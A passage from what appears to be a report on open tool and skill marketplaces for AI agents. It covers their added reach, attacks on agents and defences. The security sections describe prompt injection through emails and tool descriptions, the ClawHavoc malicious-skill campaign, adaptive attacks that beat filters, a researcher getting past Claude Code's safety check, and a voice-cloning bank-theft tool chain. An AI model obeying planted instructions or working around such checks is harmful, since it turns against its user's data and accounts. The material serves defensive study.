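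The middle column omits the maker of the host or the model. A buyer could try to hold it responsible for a defective product or a broken promise, but its terms of service may limit what it owes, and the buyer would have to show that the software, not a vague instruction, was at fault. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning could hurt users, because a seller will say that if the Assistant is the customer's tool when it enters the shop, it is still the customer's tool when it orders the wrong gloves. The judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other ways.

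## Judging how far an open marketplace widens what an agent can do

An open marketplace probably adds only a little to what a capable agent can do if the agent already has a web browser and can write and run code. It adds more for an agent limited to a short list of approved tools. In both cases, much of the benefit is greater speed, lower cost and better reliability on tasks the agent could have attempted anyway.

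An agent's reach here means the share of the tasks people want done that it can complete. The best data available are counts of tools, but these are a poor measure of reach, because a thousand tools that all return the weather forecast add about as much reach as one.

### What developers have published

In March 2026 Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, published what was then the largest such count. Stein found 73,338 candidates by searching GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and had at least one star (a user's bookmark), and adding servers from a registry called Smithery. Stein removed duplicates and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read the descriptions, remove guides and unrelated code, and list each server's tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools. The count relies on what publishers wrote, not on tests of whether the tools work.

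Claude also labelled each tool as perceiving, reasoning or acting, and matched it to the closest of 18,796 work tasks in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Stein estimated use from monthly download counts on the code libraries npm and PyPI, which were available for 3,854 of the servers.

| | Early figure | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
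| Monthly downloads of servers | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools' share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| General-purpose tools' share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Tools for software development and other IT work make up 67% of all tools, and servers that mainly offer such tools account for 90% of server downloads. Business and finance come second, with 18% of tools and 5% of server downloads.

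Much of the rise in action tools comes from servers that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer, so it is weaker evidence for a marketplace than it seems. Only 36% of the published tools act on anything, and about half just read. Thirteen servers account for 79% of downloads on npm. Stein also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a browser server with 21 tools adds 21 uses each time it is downloaded. A few popular servers could therefore have produced most of the shift from 27% to 65%. If so, the shift mainly shows that developers want general-purpose tools, which are the main alternative to a marketplace of specialised ones.

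The number of payment servers grew about 34-fold while the number of public tools grew about 36-fold, so payment servers roughly kept pace with public tools overall. However, high-stakes financial occupations have more action tools than the pattern across other occupations would predict.

Stein identified AI help by looking for traces that coding agents leave in a project's first month, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author. A single trace was enough, so the AI could have corrected one line or written the whole server. The method also misses many projects that used AI. In a sample of 197 projects, a commercial detector judged 85 descriptions to be largely AI-written, but Stein's method had found traces of AI in only 24 of those projects.

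As with MCP's software kits, download counts don't measure how often tools are called. A server that runs remotely can handle millions of calls without being downloaded. The figures also leave out private tools, which companies may use for their most important work.

Some of the labels are also unreliable. People agreed with Claude on a server's broad field of work 78% of the time, but their agreement with each other scored only 0.32 on the scale where 0 is chance. For payment abilities, the figures were 83% and 0.42. The geographic results are inconsistent. The paper gives the United States about 50% of downloads in one place and 57% in another, and gives China both 5% and 11%. The geographic data come only from PyPI, whose users are mostly Western, so they can't support much beyond the claim that American use is heavy.

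### Rare services and tools found during a task

The plainest way for a marketplace to add reach is to list services that no store would bother with, such as a regional bus operator's timetable. Stein found at least one tool for 2,060 of the 18,796 O\*NET tasks and ten or more for 766. That leaves about 1,300 tasks with between one and nine tools, which is where we'd expect to find things a reviewed store lacks. The collection includes servers for tax filing, managing medication and navigating drones. (Many of the tasks with no tool are physical, so no amount of publishing would cover them.)

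This is weak evidence of reach, though. Stein warns that matching tools to such specific tasks is unreliable, and Afsar's random sample from the MCP Registry suggests that about half of packaged servers don't run without repairs. The study also doesn't report how many of these services an agent could have reached through a website or a store, which is the number that matters most here.

Many MCP servers don't make new actions possible. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* cites a survey of nearly 100 technical leaders in which 58% of those who build MCP servers were wrapping an existing API. A wrapper saves the agent some work, but a program could already call the service. Most users in the survey had set up between two and seven servers, so they were using little of the catalogue.

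Agents could explore the marketplace for users. *MCP-Zero* describes agents that request tools while they work, so the user doesn't have to guess in advance what a task will need. If a receptionist's agent discovers halfway through a task that a patient needs a wheelchair taxi, it can look for a taxi service then. The search may miss a suitable tool, as it often did in LiveMCPBench, and the model may not use a suitable tool even when the search finds one.

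*Screenshots or Tools?* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of a small open model on 309 tasks on an ordinary computer, first with only the screen, mouse and keyboard, and then with MCP tools as well. The tools raised the success rate of the version that reasons before acting from 30.5% to 34.5%, but lowered the other version's from 25.4% to 19.5%. The second version often ignored tools, got their names wrong or announced success too early.

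Even the model that benefited called a tool in only 24% of the tasks where one applied. For the video player VLC, tools could have helped with 16 of 17 tasks, but the model never called one. When Fan and colleagues rewarded tool use in training, the model went from calling a tool in 3% of spreadsheet tasks to 33%, but its accuracy on new tasks didn't improve. Larger models probably do better. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), the source of the tasks, reports that tools improved accuracy and saved steps for most of the models it covers.

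### New combinations

A catalogue of 1,000 tools contains 499,500 possible pairs, and one of 10,000 contains about 50 million. Almost all of these pairs are useless, so their number is a poor measure of how much more an agent can do. But some are valuable, and nobody has to plan them in advance. An agent could combine a bus timetable with a dentist's free slots to find appointments that a patient without a car can get to.

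Most experiments on combinations test general ways of working, such as browsing, calling APIs or controlling the screen. *Beyond Browsing* (2024) reports that agents with both a browser and APIs did better than agents with only one of them, and used both in 78% of tasks. In *MCPWorld* (2025), an agent completed 75.1% of tasks with screen control and tools together, 70.7% with screen control alone and 53.2% with tools alone.

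*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) compared an agent that used a browser with one that wrote and ran its own commands in a terminal. The 330 test tasks were in ServiceNow, a system companies use to manage IT support. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the terminal agent solved 55 tasks that the browser agent didn't, and the browser agent solved 51 that the terminal agent didn't. Choosing the better agent for each task would have solved 89.1% of the tasks, compared with 73.6% for the terminal agent alone. Some of that gap is luck, since a second attempt with the same method would also solve a few tasks the first missed.

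An agent that had both did no better with Sonnet 4.6, at 72.1%. With the stronger Opus 4.6, it reached 83.0%, against 79.1% with the terminal alone. Combining the two can therefore extend what an agent can do somewhat, but the model has to switch between them at the right times. No agent in these experiments combined strangers' specialised tools in ways nobody had planned, as an open marketplace would allow.

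### Tools and skills that AI writes

*MCP-Zero* (2025) proposes a loop in which an agent searches for a tool, builds one if it finds nothing suitable, and registers the new tool for others to use. A marketplace that worked this way could grow without waiting for human developers, and Stein's figures on AI help suggest that coding agents already do much of the work of writing tools.

The difficulty is quality. Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Tool-Genesis* that even leading models struggled to build a precise, working tool in one attempt when given only a description of what people needed. The evidence on skills (packaged instructions) is more detailed.

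*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and host on 87 tasks, with and without skills that people had selected. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. They helped most in natural science, where the gain was 28.8 points, and less in software and mathematics, which models' training already covers well. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) checked the benchmark's code and the published attempts. By its calculation, leaving out tasks with grading problems reduced the average gain from 17.6 to 15.3 points, which is still large.

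Agents did worse with skills they wrote for themselves than with no skills. Success fell by 8 to 11.5 points in the three combinations that Li and colleagues tested this way. Sometimes the agent never opened the skill it had written, sometimes writing it used up effort the task needed, and sometimes the skill contained errors stated with confidence.

Testing seems to fix much of this. In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a skill, study where it failed, revise it and submit each revision to a separate reviewer. The table gives results for GPT-6 Luna on 83 of the same tasks.

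| Skills available | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent, untested | 42.9% |
| Selected by people | 56.4% |
| Written by the agent, tested and revised | 60.7% |

The skills that people selected were still better for science, finance and cybersecurity. The method also needs an automatic way to check results, which many real tasks don't have, and it used about 8.7 million input tokens per skill. That much computation is a reason to share skills, since one agent can do the testing and thousands can use the result, as long as they can tell a tested skill from an untested one. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in community collections, so simply adding more is unlikely to help.

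The same ability could make a marketplace less necessary. Bechard and colleagues let a terminal agent keep notes as it worked through their tasks. The notes mostly recorded pitfalls, such as a setting in the business software ERPNext that does the opposite of what its name suggests. In ServiceNow, the notes raised the success rate by 3.4 points and cut the cost per task by 44%, without any catalogue. Stein points out that agents that can build reliable tools on the spot may leave fewer tools publicly available.

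### Physical work ordered through a service

An agent can hire people for physical tasks it can't do itself, such as carrying a parcel. RentAHuman, a site that opened in February 2026, lets agents post jobs for people through an API or an MCP server. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 jobs that were publicly visible on 20 February. About a third (99) had come through the API or MCP, and the median pay was $25 per worker.

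Those 99 jobs didn't necessarily come from agents acting alone, since a person can also use an API. How much work anyone did is also unclear. Posters had marked 37 jobs as completed, but 35 of those showed no workers. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing there. The company's profile on the website of Y Combinator, a start-up investor, describes more recent uses, including data collection for robotics firms and an AI-managed laundromat, but gives no figures for completed work.

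Ordering physical work extends what an agent can do, but the workers provide the added ability. An agent with a browser can post a job on the same site, and the MCP server makes hiring more convenient.

### What a browser and a terminal already reach

The same objection applies to most of a marketplace. A browser can open any service that has a website, and an agent that writes code can call any service that has an API, provided it has an account. TheMCPCompany's specialised tools beat a browser on average, but they covered most of what the services could do, and tools in an open registry usually cover less.

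Bechard and colleagues at ServiceNow tested the patchier kind, using unmodified versions of popular open-source MCP servers for ServiceNow, ERPNext and the software-project site GitLab. They gave the same four models 729 tasks with only those tools, only a browser, or only a terminal and access to the platforms' APIs. The table gives success rates and average costs per task.

| Model | MCP tools | Browser | Terminal |
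|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1%, $0.11 | 68.9%, $0.69 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

One task was to order an iPad Pro from a company's catalogue. The agent with MCP tools found the iPad but had no tool for ordering, so it filed a support ticket. The browser agent got lost on the order page. The terminal agent made several bad requests, read the errors, tried other addresses and placed the order.

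Missing operations explain more of the gap than anything else. The ServiceNow server offered 83 tools, but agents using it completed under 19% of the tasks on that platform. The ERPNext server offered only seven, but these could create, read, change or delete any kind of record, and agents completed more than half of the tasks. When Bechard and colleagues replaced the specialised tools with a single general one that could send any request to the API, nearly all of the gap closed. OpenAI's rule against generic executors would seem to keep such a tool out of its store, so an open registry could let agents do more than the store does, though because of one very general tool rather than thousands of narrow ones.

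These results somewhat overstate how well an agent can do with a terminal, because all three platforms have good APIs and most of the tasks needed only a few calls to one system. Many websites have no public API. Even in ServiceNow, the terminal agent never managed to act as another user, which an administrator can do in a browser with two clicks. Together, the browser and the terminal still covered nearly everything in the test.

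A shared catalogue can still save agents time. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (Tham, Garcia and Hahn, 2026) describes a system that records the requests a website's own pages send, so that other agents can send the same requests without opening the pages. Across 94 websites, looking up information took an average of 0.95 seconds with a stored request and 3.4 seconds with a browser. Tham works for the company that makes the system, and the comparison leaves out the time needed to learn each request.

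Tham and colleagues also set out when an agent should pay for such a shortcut:

fee < cost of waiting + cost of computing + cost of tokens + (chance of failure × cost of retrying)

Suppose one browser visit costs 4 cents in waiting, computing and tokens, and one visit in five fails and has to be repeated for another 4 cents. The right-hand side is then 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8 cents. The agent saves money by using the tool if the fee is one cent, but would go back to the browser if the fee were six cents. As browser agents become cheaper and more reliable, publishers of this kind of tool will have to charge less.

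A marketplace widens what an agent can do, in the stricter sense, only when it supplies something the agent can't get by browsing or programming. That might be a laboratory instrument whose owner offers it only through MCP, or a shop that accepts agents through its own tools but blocks them on its website. Such cases surely exist, but no one has published a count of them.

### An illustrative estimate

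More coverage isn't worth much if the agent then fails to find the tool, can't get permission to use it or uses it badly. A simple way to combine these steps is

reach = share of wanted tasks covered × chance found × chance permitted × chance used successfully

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The values below are invented to show how the steps interact, and they exclude the browser for now.

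| | Reviewed store | Open marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted tasks covered | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Found | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Permitted | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Used successfully | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Reach | 34% | 41% |

The marketplace covers twice as many tasks as the store, but its reach is only about a fifth greater. The store's list is short, hosts and employers are more willing to allow its tools, and somebody has checked that they work. If the marketplace matched the store on those three steps, its reach would be 67%. Given the table's other values, it has to cover 65% of wanted tasks to match the store's reach.

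Better models would mainly raise the last factor, the chance of using a tool successfully. If it rose to 0.95 for both, an agent would complete 49% of tasks with the marketplace and 35% with the store. The marketplace would gain more because agents fail more often with its tools. Better models would also write better searches. Permission depends on users, employers and services, while coverage depends on publishers. Coding agents may increase coverage by making tools easier to write.

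The marketplace's advantage over the store shrinks if the agent also has a browser and a terminal. Suppose the agent can already complete 60% of wanted tasks with these, and its chance of completing each remaining task with specialised tools is the same as in the table. It then completes 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.335 ≈ 73% with the store and 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.410 ≈ 76% with the marketplace. The advantage falls from about seven percentage points to three. It could be smaller if tasks that can't be done with a browser also tend to be harder to do with specialised tools, or larger if publishers concentrate on services that can't be used through a browser. The estimate also weights every task equally, although a laboratory that needs one rare instrument may care more about that tool than all the others.

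## Protecting an agent from hostile tools and planted instructions

An open marketplace exposes an agent to text written by strangers and puts strangers' code on the machines it uses. Either can make the agent act against its user's interests. The text is dangerous because the user's request, the tool definitions, incoming emails and the results of calls all reach the language model as tokens in a single sequence. Markers show where each piece came from, and training teaches models to give the user's words more weight, but nothing guarantees that a model will treat an email only as information rather than as instructions to follow.

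Willison coined the term prompt injection for attacks that exploit this. The name alludes to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for other data, such as a surname. Databases can now receive commands and data separately, so text entered in the surname field never runs as a command. Language models have no equally strict separation. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns that models can't reliably judge how much weight to give an instruction based on its source.

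### Two routes to the agent

Planted instructions arrive in material that a legitimate tool fetches. Suppose the receptionist's agent reads patients' messages to find out who wants a new appointment. Anyone who can write to the practice can then send text that the model will read, including a request to send the day's patient list to an outside address. No review of the messaging tool would have prevented this, because the tool worked correctly and its publisher did nothing wrong.

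A hostile tool comes from a dishonest publisher, or from somebody who has taken over an honest publisher's account. It can do harm in four ways:

- Its **description** can mislead the model before any call. The agent may never call the tool and still change how it uses others.
- Its **results** can contain instructions, or can simply be false.
- A later **update** can change a tool that somebody has already checked.
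- Its **code**, if it runs on the user's computer, can steal files without involving the model at all.

Skills are especially exposed because an agent is supposed to follow the instructions in them. *MalSkillBench* (2026) distinguishes malicious listings, which can make agents choose a skill, from malicious instructions and malicious scripts. Researchers have studied scripts less than instructions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill has all of the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through every account the agent is logged in to. The services receive only valid requests, as with any confused deputy.

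### Flaws, suspicions and proven malice

In *LLM Platform Security* (2023), Iqbal and colleagues raised these concerns about the first ChatGPT plugins. They drew up a systematic list of possible attacks and examined OpenAI's plugins for them. They found numerous plugins with the potential to carry out attacks on the list, but did not show that any had done so. They also called OpenAI's review process "frail", partly on anecdotal evidence.

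Studies of today's skill marketplaces give much larger numbers, but they count different things. A flaw is an exploitable weakness, usually left by an honest author. A suspicious pattern is something that malicious packages often do and legitimate ones sometimes do, such as reading a file of access keys. Proving that a package is malicious takes more, such as running it on an isolated computer and watching it steal something.

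*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for flaws in skills collected from two marketplaces in December 2025. The researchers removed duplicates, very short skills and 7,353 skills whose code had already disappeared. They warn that the skills with missing code probably included a higher proportion of malicious ones than the rest. *SkillProbe* (2026) reports the result and adds that skills with scripts were about twice as likely to have a flaw. *Context Matters* (2026) compares how many skills three marketplaces' own scanners flag as suspicious. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) describes a search for skills whose behaviour proved malicious.

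| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | Skills with at least one flaw | 26.1% of 31,132 |
| *Context Matters* | Skills that marketplaces flag as suspicious | 46.8% on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh, 6% on SkillsDirectory |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | Skills confirmed malicious by their behaviour | 157 from a snapshot of 98,380 (0.16%) |

The claims that a quarter of skills are "dangerous" and that fewer than 1 in 600 are could therefore both be accurate. The smallest figure is best read as a minimum, since a harmful skill may do nothing harmful during testing.

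The rarity of proven malice also makes a scanner's warning weak evidence that a skill is malicious. Suppose 0.16% of skills are malicious and a scanner catches all of them. About 1 flagged skill in 38 is malicious if the scanner flags 6% of all skills, and about 1 in 290 if it flags 46.8%. These figures are rough because the studies cover different marketplaces, but the true rate of malice would have to be many times higher before most warnings were justified.

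Scan results also depend on which listings are sampled. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a scan of 6,309 listings from July and August, deliberately left out the most popular skills, which others already watch, and those that hardly anyone installs. At least half of its 2,392 publishers had a single listing, but one had 266, so one publisher's habits can noticeably change the rate for a whole marketplace.

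These counts all concern skills, which a scanner can read in full. A remote MCP server is harder to check because outsiders see only its definitions and results. Researchers counted documentation errors in 10,831 MCP servers, but those errors are not evidence of malice.

### The ClawHub campaign

The best-documented attack on a marketplace of this kind happened in early 2026 on ClawHub, where people find skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant they run on their own computers. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Koi Security audited 2,857 of these skills and found 341 malicious ones. All but six belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Its skills were disguised as ordinary helpers, such as a video summariser, and used fake prerequisites to install a program that steals data from Macs.

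Another security company, Antiy, followed with a report called *ClawHavoc*. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), by 5 February Antiy had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677. The malware collected saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that give programs access to paid services and servers.

The campaign required few resources, since publishing a skill took only one instruction file and an account more than a week old. The organisers gave their skills names close to those of popular ones, and inflated download counts and ratings to rank above the originals. ClawHub didn't verify identities, so nobody could have told the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance.

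Estimates of the share of ClawHub skills that were malicious vary. Koi found 12% among the skills it examined, while Unit 42 cites an estimate of about 17% from the security company Bitdefender. Both are far above the 0.16% in the wider snapshot, probably because a few accounts had flooded one young marketplace. These percentages measure the packages on offer. The number of victims depends on who installed them, which can't be judged from inflated download counts.

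### The first defences to apply

The simplest protection is to load fewer tools. A tool's description can't mislead the model if the host never shows it, and a planted instruction can't make an agent use a tool it doesn't have. An agent that only answers questions about free slots needs `list_free_slots` but not `move_appointment`. But removing narrow tools achieves little if the agent keeps a browser or terminal that can do the same things.

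The builder can then pin the version of each remaining tool. The host stores a fingerprint, a short string calculated from the package's contents, and refuses to run any copy that doesn't match. With a remote server, the host can fingerprint the tool definitions and require a new review when one changes, though the code behind them can still change without the host detecting it. Pinning protects against a bad update, but it wouldn't have helped against a ClawHavoc skill that was malicious from the start. It also delays security fixes until somebody approves them.

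Publisher checks help protect that first installation. Requiring proof of domain ownership stops a stranger from publishing under the dental supplier's name, but not under a name that differs by one letter. Verifying the publisher's identity offers more protection, because a banned publisher can't simply open another account. Download counts and ratings aren't a substitute for these checks, as ClawHavoc showed.

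The next defense is to scan published skills. ClawHub now compares them with known malware and has a language model examine their code. These checks catch such malware, along with access keys left in the code and openly written prompt injections. Other detectors use less information. The one in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reads only the text of a skill's instruction file, and the people who checked its findings also read only that text. The detector can screen a large marketplace without running anything dangerous, but it will miss malicious code that appears only in a script.

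### Private data, untrusted text and outward action

All four measures reduce the chance that an agent encounters a hostile tool or planted instruction. A builder also has to limit the damage when it does. Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, collect the data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

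Of the three ingredients, the route by which stolen data leaves is the easiest to overlook. Sending an email is an obvious route, but loading an image can also leak data, because the image's web address can contain the stolen text. Willison notes that companies promptly fixed most reported attacks on their products, usually by closing such a route. Nobody closes these routes for users who combine tools from different publishers themselves. A single tool may even supply all three ingredients, as with a GitHub server that could read public comments, open private code and publish changes.

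Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule. In one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, somebody must supervise the agent. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changes such as deleting a file, which can do harm even if no data leaves the system.

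The dental practice could follow the rule in three ways:

| Property removed | What the agent does | What is left to staff |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text | Moves appointments and texts patients when staff ask | Reading patients' messages |
| Private data | Answers messages about prices and opening hours | Anything involving a patient's record |
| Outward action | Reads messages and the diary, drafts replies, proposes moves | Approving and sending them |

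The first design is safe only if the diary contains nothing that patients typed, such as a note on an online booking. Builders often overlook text from outsiders because, once stored, it looks like the practice's own data.

Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. The agent might research on the open web without access to private data, then lose its outside connections before it opens internal files. The change must go only one way, because any planted instruction from the web would still be in the conversation. Meta doesn't present the rule as complete. The rule doesn't prevent an agent's own mistakes, and a supervisor who approves everything without reading it provides no protection.

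### CaMeL fixes the plan first

The Rule of Two excludes many useful tasks. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is designed to permit more of them by controlling how untrusted text can affect an agent. As *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes it, CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program before the agent fetches any untrusted text. The quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the plan.

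Suppose the receptionist asks the agent to send crown order 118 to the address in the dental lab's latest email. The plan might be:

```python
email = read_latest_email(sender="Bright Dental Lab")
address = ask_quarantined("Which address takes new orders?", email)
order = read_file("crown-order-118.pdf")
send_email(to=address, attachment=order)
```

A planted instruction in the email can't add a fifth line to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the email. It can still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. Here `address` comes from an outsider's email, and only the practice and the lab may read `order`. Before `send_email` runs, the interpreter checks these tags against a policy. If the policy lets the order go only to its permitted readers, the interpreter blocks the email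 to the attacker. It would also block a legitimate email if the lab had moved to an address the practice hadn't recorded.

The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, chat, banking and travel systems, and 35 attacker goals. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL's code, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when nobody was attacking. The paper's own rival system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a more favourable summary of CaMeL's AgentDojo results, with nearly all attacks eliminated and "comparable task performance".

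Differences in models and set-up probably explain much of this disagreement. CaMeL's planner has to write code for a tool's results before seeing them, so it needs a description of their format. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, had to add those descriptions, as CaMeL's developers had done. In their tests on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, so better planners evidently lose less.

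CaMeL also uses more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the median AgentDojo task, run on GPT-4o, took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence.

The protection can fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinator. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, and 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately. Each time an attack still succeeded, one agent had copied untrusted text into its message to another, which treated the message as its user's instruction. No attack succeeded when the researchers made agents pass such text through a separate channel that the receiving planner couldn't read. On AssetOpsBench, this extra restriction lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average.

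CaMeL doesn't work for tasks such as "Read the lab's email and do whatever it asks", because the email would have to set the plan, which CaMeL doesn't allow. It also doesn't protect against false information. A dishonest service can still report the wrong price, and that price can determine which of the plan's existing branches runs.

### Filters against attackers who adapt

Many products use a simpler defence, a filter that looks for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Willison argues that catching 95% of attacks would be a failing result by the standards of web security. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 20 attempts would get through about 64% of the time.

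Attackers can also study the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their automated attacks repeatedly generated text, scored how close it came to succeeding, and modified the best versions. They also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. The adaptive attacks beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

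A fixed test can be misleading, as two of the defences show. One marks the trusted parts of the text, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted part. AgentDojo's stock attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an automated search designed for each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with plenty of computing power, so their figures show whether a defence can be broken, not how often criminals will make the effort.

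A more recent case involves Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has an automatic safety check that replaces many requests for the user's approval. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, recounts that an outside firm ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each without success. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time, on a small sample. He used a website that presented the agent with a series of ordinary obstacles and contained no harmful requests. The agent worked around the obstacles in reasonable ways and ended up running the attacker's code.

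A filter that searches for hostile instructions would miss an attack like that, because the attack contains none. A plan fixed in advance should work better, because a plan for summarising a web page has no step for running downloaded files.

### How well current models resist

Training has made models much harder to fool, though some far more than others. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with government institutes and leading AI labs. In most of the 41 scenarios, the attacker had to make an agent do something harmful and hide it from the user in its final reply. In one, the attacker had to get an email assistant to mark a message about an important deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

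The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant. Successes accumulated at a steady rate throughout, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, advantages real attackers usually lack. But each had only one turn to fool the agent. The contest now recurs with new scenarios and ran several times between January and August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

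Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, gives results from July for a benchmark based on the contest:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. At least one of 15 attempts succeeded against Sol 20% of the time, compared with the 38% expected if attempts were independent. Repeated attempts therefore tend to fail in the same scenarios, and a model is much easier to fool in some situations than its average suggests.

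Even a 0.2% success rate is worrying at the scale of a marketplace. If 100,000 agents read the same planted text, the attacker gains control of about 200 of them.

The type of agent matters as well. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against the older Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, 57.1% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. Opus 5 has since scored 0% across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. That is real progress, but Rehberger's result is a reason not to treat a zero as a guarantee. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a newer benchmark built around long office tasks, reports successful attacks on frontier models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4. (PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks.)

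### When anyone may publish

An attacker can test a package with the public scanners before listing it and return under a new name after a ban. In an open registry, scans and publisher checks make hostile tools rarer, but they can't limit the damage from one that gets through. Pinning a tool's version still works if the first version wasn't malicious.

The Rule of Two is much harder to satisfy when tools come from strangers. Such a tool brings untrusted text into the conversation through its description and results, and every call to a remote tool sends the inputs to its provider's server. An agent that holds private data therefore has all three of the rule's properties once it loads a single unreviewed remote tool.

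CaMeL is also vulnerable to hostile tool descriptions, because it treats descriptions as trusted and they reach the privileged model directly. Someone other than the publisher therefore has to write or check them. That person would often have to add the format of the tool's results as well, since many publishers leave it out.

The most reliable defences work even when nobody recognises that a tool is hostile. Downloaded code can run in an isolated environment with no access to the user's files, accounts or network. For a remote tool, the host can restrict what it sends and what it accepts back. With the travel-time service that the receptionist's agent found for itself, the host could send two postcodes with no name attached and accept only a whole number of minutes in return. A dishonest service could still give the wrong time and make a patient late, but it couldn't use its reply to tell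 the agent to forward the patient list.

Many tools can't work under such tight restrictions. A service that checks a patient's insurance needs personal details, and one that summarises medical guidance has to return free text. An agent that holds patients' records should use services like these only if somebody has vetted the publisher, or if a person checks what the agent does with the answer.

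## Limiting harm from the model's own choice of actions

An agent can do damage even when nobody is attacking it. It may make a mistake, do more than its user asked, carry out a request it should refuse, or make several calls that are harmless individually but harmful together. Defences against planted instructions and dishonest publishers help only a little, because the instructions may come from the agent's own user and the tools may work as described.

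Schneier and Nathan Sanders warned early about harmful combinations of tools in *LLMs and Tool Use* (2023), an essay prompted by Microsoft's TaskMatrix.AI proposal. In their example, an agent finds someone's phone number, calls to record the person's voice, and guesses which bank they use. It then imitates the voice to get the password reset, and donates all the money in the account to a political party. Each step needs only an ordinary tool, such as a web search or a bank's app. Schneier and Sanders thought that tools for looking things up and calculating carried little risk, that tools for messaging other people or operating locks and machines carried much more, and that combining them amplified the risks of each. They had no experimental evidence, and weren't sure how well models would learn to use tools. Models have since become good at it, so lack of skill now does much less to limit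 harm.

### A deleted database

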